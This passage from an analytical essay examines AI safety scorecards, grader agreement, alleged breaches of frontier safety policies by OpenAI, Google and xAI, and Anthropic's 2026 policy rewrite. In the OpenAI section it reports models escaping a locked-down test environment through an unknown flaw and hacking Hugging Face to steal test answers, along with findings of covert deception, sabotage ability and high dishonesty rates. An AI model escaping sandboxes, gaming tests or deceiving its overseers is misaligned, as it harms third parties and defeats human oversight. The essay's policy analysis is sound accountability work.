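The institute lowered OpenAI's score from 2.31 in the previous edition, just enough for a C+, to 2.28, a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C, but the gap between their scores was nine times as large as the 0.03-point drop that moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

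A company's scaling policy makes up only a sixth of its overall grade. For that domain the index uses four indicators from SaferAI and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but the institute's own reviewers do the grading. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- without having published a policy at all. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings mostly reflect the Chinese regulations they operate under. This is a defensible way to grade safety practices, but a reader who took the column for a ranking of documents would conclude that xAI's policy was only slightly better than nothing. (That may be true, of course.)

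The other domains include some indicators that a company could fail for reasons unrelated to the danger of its models. One is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who thinks such a prohibition would be a mistake has reason to discount the information-sharing grade a little.

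The survey is meant to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. xAI skipped it for the first time since the index began. It also fell from fourth place to seventh, though there is no way to tell how much the missing answers contributed. Companies have also become less helpful to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how open they are about their models. The share that agreed to its request for reports on themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

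When a company does answer, the Future of Life Institute has to assume the answer is truthful because it can't verify individual claims. The institute also says it has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that is merely secretive.

### Meta against Google DeepMind

OpenAI scored 83% for its White House commitments and 33% for its scaling policy, and it has a C on the AI Safety Index. These grades are compatible because they measure different things. Scorecards are harder to interpret when they rank the same companies in different orders.

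| Scorecard | What the graders assessed | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the scaling policy | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | 5% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on White House commitments | 66.7% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Safety frameworks domain | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety frameworks domain | D+ | C+ |
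| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety frameworks domain | C- | C |

Only SaferAI's study ranks Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues say this is because Meta commits more explicitly to working out how a disaster could happen and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's policy relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They add that other scorecards also cover research output and system cards, and that the different results complement each other.

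Meta's lead is also very small. With equal weights, its average is 21.25 and Google DeepMind's is 20.5. Many people would think safeguards matter more than the other dimensions. If we count risk treatment twice for that reason, Meta's score becomes (23 + 27 + 20 + 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0 and Google DeepMind's becomes (22 + 21 + 27 + 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8, so the order reverses. Counting it about one and a half times would be enough to reverse the order. If we leave governance out, the two companies tie on the rounded figures in the table.

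First place is just as fragile, since OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if we double the weight of either risk identification or risk analysis. But no choice of weights for the four dimensions could put Cohere above Anthropic or OpenAI, because it scores lower than both on all four. The study can therefore support a claim that some policies are much more thorough than others, but not a claim about which of two policies ranked next to each other is better.

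Weights alone don't explain the AI Lab Watch result, however. Even if treatment were the only dimension that counted, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 7 points, but AI Lab Watch puts it 15 points ahead. The rest of the difference must come from what the graders looked at and how they marked it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, graded companies on what they were doing for safety as well as what they had promised. He weighted the criteria by their importance for safety and by how informative they were about a company.

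When Stein-Perlman announced the final version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. One reader told him to drop the percentages and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman thought the numbers were still much better than nothing, and one of the site's designers said they helped visitors find the interesting parts. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

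A higher score on any of these scorecards doesn't necessarily mean that a company is safer. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is a share of the marks available on a checklist, and it doesn't mean that the company has removed a third of the risk or done a third of the necessary work. A company that went from 34% to 54% by copying its peers' best paragraphs might be much safer or no safer.

### Whether graders agree with each other

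If two careful people apply the same criteria to the same company and get different scores, the score depends partly on who did the grading. This is easy to test, but almost nobody has published a test.

Two members of Wang and colleagues' team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they gave the same answer on 363, or 75.6%. The team calls this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. There were only two possible answers, and a little over half of the final ones were "yes", so two people guessing at those odds would have agreed about half the time. The graders' agreement was about midway between that level and perfect agreement.

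The remaining 117 disagreements average about seven of the 30 indicators per company. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so a single changed answer could have altered the order at the top. All the authors discussed each disagreement, settled on a final score, and refined the criteria as they went. A new pair of graders using the finished criteria might well agree more often. According to Wang and colleagues, ambiguous wording in the commitments and differences in how much detail companies had published were core sources of the disagreement.

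The other scorecards provide less information about how much their graders agreed. At SaferAI, one person gave each initial score and the reviewers then examined it, which can catch mistakes but doesn't show what scores the reviewers would have given independently. Stelling and colleagues say they continued until disagreements were minimal, but they don't report a rate. The Future of Life Institute uses several graders for its index but keeps their individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that one reviewer gave an A and another an F. Publishing the spread of grades without names would show which, with no obvious drawback. A Delphi study of the kind that Alaga and colleagues proposed would have produced grades from before and after discussion, but none of these groups ran one.

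The safety frameworks domain of the index is the closest thing to an independent check on SaferAI, since different people graded companies under the same four headings. The comparison is imperfect because the dates and some of the policies differ. Both groups put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, but they seem to have disagreed about Google DeepMind, which published a new version of its policy in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores on four criteria because of changes in that version, while the institute's reviewers raised its grade from a D+ in July to a C+ in December, level with Anthropic.

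They may have been reacting to different parts of the same revision. The new version covered more dangers, including harmful manipulation, which the institute later listed as progress. It was also less specific. Google DeepMind had previously named three internal councils that helped oversee the policy, but now referred only to an "appropriate governance function". A grader would have raised or lowered the score depending on whether they cared more about which dangers a policy covers or how easily it can be checked.

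### Vague wording and immature science

Companies can reasonably object that SaferAI marks them down for vague wording when the science of AI risk is still young. A company that doesn't know which test result means danger could be precise only by making up a number, and it might then be stuck with that number. Sam Bowman's warning about premature detail is a version of this argument. On this view, a company may score low for vagueness because it is honest about what it doesn't know.

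Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They say that flexible language may be pragmatic, and that policies have two possible uses. If a policy is mainly meant to help a company learn how to manage risk, loose commitments and frequent changes may be appropriate. These features are a problem if the policy is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account, because nobody can check a promise to do something "as appropriate". They don't say which use is right, but they conclude that current policies are better suited to helping companies learn.

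Their other reply rests on the peer ceiling. If one company can make a specific promise, another can't easily argue that the state of the science rules it out. This argument is more convincing for some dimensions than for others. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, and most of what is missing has little to do with AI research. Banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, so the state of the science doesn't explain why an AI company hasn't done so, or hasn't said so in its policy.

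The objection is much stronger in risk analysis, where a company that copied the best of the twelve policies would still score only 39% on SaferAI's criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. The same goes for measures against loss of control, where the median score is 6% and even the leading companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

Companies added some of the vagueness when they revised their policies, though. Google DeepMind's policy used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI research speeding up dangerously. The September 2025 version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure. xAI's February 2025 draft said what the company "would" do, but the August version said what it "may" do. Both companies may have learned that their original commitments were mistaken, but Stelling and colleagues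 found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were correcting mistakes or giving themselves more freedom.

Several companies also reserve the right to judge their risks against what their competitors are doing. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which SaferAI graded, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer pressed ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. The argument for such clauses is that a company with fixed standards could lose ground to a reckless rival without making anyone safer. The drawback is that every company's standards can fall as soon as one company's do. Companies would still have to make this decision about competition even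 if they had better measurements of what models can do.

Companies that want to keep their flexibility can still earn marks on some of SaferAI's criteria by letting a third party verify what they do, even if their promises are loose.

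## Disputes over whether OpenAI, Google and xAI followed their policies

Most scorecards grade what a company has written, so a company can break its policy without lowering its score. To find a breach, someone has to compare a particular release with the policy in force that day. The Midas Project tries to do this. In February 2025 it published a report on how well the sixteen original Seoul signatories had followed through on their commitments (Midas Project, 2025), and it now records changes and violations on a dashboard called Watchtower.

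Three of its allegations concern OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each company had a rule about what it would do when a model reached a certain point, and then released a model that seemed to fall under the rule. None has acknowledged a breach.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

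OpenAI's table of thresholds lists each capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". If a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) were also good at hacking, it might get around the controls OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

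The risk column describes this danger in a sentence that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project said the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked.

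In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the passage unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. According to the Midas Project, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also investigated and found the language clear.

The table's layout supports them. OpenAI lists its obligations in the safeguards column, where the only condition is large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's staff were already using early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, and the company's defence did not depend on the scale of that use. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, whose suggested response is a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model that is High in any category, including biology. If the cybersecurity entry also covered only autonomous models, it would add very little.

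OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose. The sentence about autonomy is the table's only explanation of why a misaligned hacker would be dangerous, so a model that can't act alone arguably doesn't pose that danger. The rule was also already confusing when the framework was new. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. He suggested in a footnote that OpenAI might require them only in combination with autonomy, and complained that working out the meaning took "some exegesis".

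Another part of the framework helps to reconcile the two columns. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So the natural reading is that every High cybersecurity model in wide internal use needs the safeguards, but that OpenAI can meet this requirement by demonstrating that the model cannot act alone. OpenAI's interpretation would let it skip that demonstration. I think the critics have the stronger argument, although the text is not as clear as Mowshowitz says.

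### Could OpenAI rule out autonomy?

OpenAI might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the wording. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, such as the public benchmark TerminalBench. Mowshowitz argued that if a company can't rule out a dangerous capability, it should treat the model as having it.

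OpenAI had followed this principle for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High capability level, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. For autonomy it did the opposite, treating the lack of evidence as a reason to assume that the model fell short. OpenAI had no agreed level at which autonomy test results would count as concerning, so it would be hard to defend the difference by saying that only the cybersecurity results were.

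The published evidence on autonomy is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular gave it a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and it solved none.

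An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The second complaint seems right whichever reading of the rule is correct, because OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document as the model's results, too late for outsiders to object.

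Outsiders would normally have trouble showing that the safeguards were missing, because OpenAI's standard is that they should "sufficiently minimize the risk", which Stein-Perlman had criticised as having almost no content. In this case, OpenAI provided the evidence in its system card. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, with a system that reviewed activity only after a delay. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it justifies its protections.

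An outsider could therefore establish that OpenAI had rated the model High, that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of its own standard, and that the policy, on its more natural reading, required better monitoring. An outsider could not establish whether the model had long-range autonomy, and apparently OpenAI did not know either.

None of this means the release was dangerous. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested the model was unlikely to misbehave, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. Apollo also found that the model was considerably better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it.

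### Has any authority ruled?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish or face fines. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

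In July OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a locked-down test environment by using a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the hack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

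The attack made OpenAI's February defence much harder to use for its newer models, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. It also exposed another gap in the rule, which covers "large-scale internal deployment". The models escaped during a test, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI counts a test as deployment, even one that runs many copies of a model. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all agentic uses of its Astra model for misalignment, including in training and evaluation, and that its monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

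The attack also started a dispute over whether the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, at which the company had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can either find and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that Johnston thought the models met a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute.

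Johnston's doubt applies only to the first route. A dispute over the second would be about whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was well defended, and OpenAI hadn't defined those terms either. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened an investigation in September, after the attack, and later subpoenaed OpenAI. The state sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

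The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company. No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if the state wins, the judgment may not settle what the framework required in February.

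Meanwhile, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). As with the missing GPT-4o ratings of 2024, outsiders can look for the documents without having to interpret a threshold.

### Deep Think and the "material increase"

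A week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new assessment of the update's dangers at the time.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google did not define "material".

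When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz described Google's corrected position as being that it did not think the improvement technically triggered the framework's requirements, but had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

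A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's name for a system card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for that week while Google pointed to evaluations of its predecessor. The inference is reasonable given the timing, but only Google could confirm it.

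The increase seems material in any ordinary sense of the word, since the score is 2.7 times as high. Google could reply that the comparison is unfair because Deep Think spends more computing power on each question than the ordinary model, and that the previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline. Google could also argue that skill at abstract puzzles doesn't necessarily help anyone build a weapon. That would be a decent argument for a different rule, but the one Google wrote refers to performance in general.

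Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes testing the model on reasoning, maths, code, physics and chemistry. Good results on these tests are one reason to want a risk assessment, but they can't replace one. A chemistry score doesn't measure how much the model would help someone trying to make a nerve agent, or how well its safeguards would stop them.

Even if everyone agreed that the increase was material, this wouldn't prove a breach, because the sentence in question commits Google to conducting an assessment but doesn't mention publishing it. The extra evaluations might have amounted to a full assessment, in which case Google complied while denying that it had to, or they might have been a few quick checks. Outsiders could establish that performance had jumped and that Google's first answer was incomplete, but they couldn't tell whether Google had complied without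 documents they hadn't seen.

Google revised the framework in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review, welcomed the revision because it makes clearer when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model.

### xAI and the 50% limit

The dispute over xAI concerned its 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. xAI published the limit in its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline (xAI, 2025). MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then measures how often the model lies when pressured to say something else.

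xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) less than a week later. The model, which writes software and can edit files and run programs as it works, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

The xAI case was easier for outsiders to judge because they only had to compare two numbers, 71.9 and 50. Both came from xAI, and since MASK is public, an outsider with access to the model could rerun the test. Critics of OpenAI had to compare columns in a table and argue about what a preposition applied to, and critics of Google had to decide what "material" meant.

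xAI gave its reasons for releasing the model in the card. It expected people to use Grok Code Fast 1 for coding and not as a general assistant, so the MASK results did not "currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and so presented a low risk of malicious use and loss of control.

The dispute was therefore about whether the limit covered coding models. The policy applied the limit to "system deployment" and stated no exception for such models, so xAI in effect added one after seeing the score. xAI could also have cited the policy's introduction, which says that it "may utilize" the thresholds. But if that phrase made the limit optional, the limit was never a commitment. The more natural conclusion is that xAI broke its rule and gave reasons for thinking the breach was harmless.

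Those reasons are not very convincing. Stein-Perlman, in a postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, wondered what analysis of loss-of-control risk would leave out agentic coding. The Midas Project says the risk is arguably greater for models that act on their own. Someone might check a chatbot's false answer, but if a coding agent lies about what it has done to a company's software, the mistake may stay there for months. xAI's point about weaker capabilities is better, because a less capable model can do less damage, but xAI's limit made no allowance for capability.

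The limit was also a poor measure of safety. In the AI Lab Watch version of the post, Stein-Perlman wrote that MASK had "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could pass by telling the truth about simple facts and still be dangerous when given control of a computer. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, according to the Midas Project. That was within the limit by only one percentage point, and small changes in how someone runs a benchmark can move the score.

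Because xAI's limit was a number, it was easy to show that xAI had exceeded it. But it wasn't clear from the number which models the limit should cover or whether staying under it would make anyone safe. xAI could have listed the covered models in advance, but finding out whether the limit made anyone safe would have required a better test.

### Does scrutiny punish specific promises?

Mistral hadn't published a scaling policy, so nobody could have accused it of breaking one in any of these ways. If critics mostly pursue companies that make precise promises and report awkward results, a company that wants to avoid criticism will promise and report less.

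Some of the critics also worry about punishing companies for being open. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken California's law, but noted that enforcing it would mean punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, had rejected OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. When Google released Deep Think without a system card, he warned of "really bad incentives" if companies that do nothing "get a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny.

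The companies' later behaviour offers some support for the objection. OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework to make the narrower meaning explicit. xAI still promised quantitative thresholds in the framework it wrote in December 2025 to comply with California law (xAI, 2025). By June 2026 it had dropped its MASK limit, though it still listed a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours it evaluates (xAI, 2026). Google's revision, however, seems to have made its rule clearer. We don't know how much the criticism influenced any of these changes.

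One reply is that a specific promise has little value if nobody checks whether it was kept. Governments and the public give the companies credit for these policies. In the group's 2025 announcement, Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned against letting companies enjoy "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. If critics ignored breaches to encourage more promises, they would mainly encourage promises that companies didn't intend to keep.

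Johnston replied that SB 53 demands very little. A company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have published its clarification before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI could have exempted coding models in a policy it had written only days earlier. This makes the scrutiny seem fair to the companies, but it also shows that they can escape it by weakening a rule before they would break it. The Midas Project also criticises this practice, and its main example is Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite.

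Critics can reduce the problem by also criticizing companies that make vague promises or none. A tracker could record separately whether a company has made a promise, how specific it is and whether the company has kept it. A company that broke one of ten specific promises would then look better than one that had made none. SaferAI's scorecard already does part of this by giving higher scores for firm wording. Still, accusing OpenAI of breaking its rules will probably attract more attention than pointing out that another company has none.

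The Midas Project would prefer that AI companies not set their own standards. It points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that public companies must follow. If all AI companies had to meet the same specific standard, none would gain an advantage by being vague. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The Midas Project agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but thinks these disputes show the problem with letting the companies write them.

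A common standard for policies would not be enough if companies could still withhold the evidence. Outsiders could make a strong case against xAI because it had published the 71.9% score, and against OpenAI because it had admitted that its monitoring fell short. They could prove the least against Google, which had published no new risk assessment when it released the updated Deep Think. Someone with access to Google's unpublished evaluations could probably have found out fairly quickly whether they met the framework's requirements.

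## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and what readers thought it had promised

Anthropic adopted its rewritten scaling policy, which the Midas Project criticises, on 24 February 2026. Many people had believed that the old policy committed Anthropic to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The new one contained no general promise to stop, and people argued about whether Anthropic had ever made one.

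### The old promise and its footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic said it would start with temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from users, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to go beyond temporary measures.

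If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

A footnote to the paragraph on how Anthropic could amend the policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. This exception applied only if the competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, and was putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic had widened the exception in October 2024 from the "white knight clause" of 2023.

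### From commitments to recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

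| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Temporary measures, then withdrawing the model, deleting its weights or pausing training | Commitments to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Competitors without matching safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic doesn't commit to the stronger safeguards in the first place |
| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Required for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry |
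| A model that can do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A risk report every three to six months as well |

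For each threshold, Anthropic now lists separately what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is much more demanding. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it includes security that would stop most state-backed thieves and controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic's own list for the same models includes ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development work and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

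Anthropic kept two commitments to delay. One applies when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it requires Anthropic to match them before going ahead. Neither applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case people worry about most.

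*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, they write, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will add more only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches would have much the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't know, and in those cases its safeguards will now stay weak when they would previously have stayed strong.

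### What had Anthropic promised?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal had also suggested an exception if incautious developers rushed ahead. Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

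Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had given him this impression. He said they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and in almost every such conversation had said he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He cited an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger answered that he had been responding to a different complaint, that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. The conditions were "right in the text", he said, and he had never claimed that the text wouldn't change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a user it is committed to never sharing private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

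Nobody can check what Anthropic's staff said in private. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in such claims, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

But people outside these conversations had understood the policy the same way. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's co-director Sarah Myers West described it as a pledge to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its core safety commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, didn't dispute that the company had made such a commitment. He told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to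 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The critics' best evidence is in the new policy, where Anthropic wrote that the old one had committed it to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with the footnote, and it suggests that Anthropic had also thought of the promise as unconditional, or nearly so. Anthropic had even rejected the footnote's reasoning in the 2023 version. A commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted a line from that version to the effect that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

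The footnote doesn't explain the rewrite, because Anthropic never invoked the footnote. Doing so would have required the company to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. Anthropic instead used its power to amend the policy, which it could do without meeting those conditions. Karnofsky disputed the idea that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked, because he had started pushing for this revision in February 2025 and found the process long and laborious. That is somewhat reassuring, but the process took place inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see it or count on it. They could learn from the old policy what Anthropic had to do while it was in force, but not how long it would stay in force.

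### A second reading

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old commitment had an exception anyway. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option. They thought a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

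They also valued what Anthropic had added. The risk reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why it decided to go ahead. It also kept its existing safeguards. But they still saw a drawback, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they didn't expect the same effect if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report.

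How much was lost depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the promise. A reader who thought there was a one in five chance of a pause will regret the change more than one who thought there was no chance. Williams and Freund also named promises Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability level. The collective action problem, which explains why a company might not want to pause alone, doesn't explain why it can't seek its own board's approval.

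Much of the new policy's value depends on how good the reports and roadmaps are. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the text forces them to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on those with poor ones. He was asked why the policy wasn't designed to improve a company where nobody valued safety, which is close to what Bowman's LeCun test requires. He answered that this had never been a good goal, because he thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to write such detailed rules without making them too rigid. If he is right, outsiders will learn less from grading a policy's text, as most scorecards do, and will have to judge the reports instead.

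### The pressure to find no danger

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next major thresholds within two years. People generally understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Deciding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic.

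Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to say the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, and he later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives.

The admission is credible because it makes the company look worse. The reassurance is worth less, since people under this kind of pressure aren't the best judges of whether they gave in to it. (One commenter also complained that others had ignored Karnofsky's own financial interest in Anthropic, through his marriage.)

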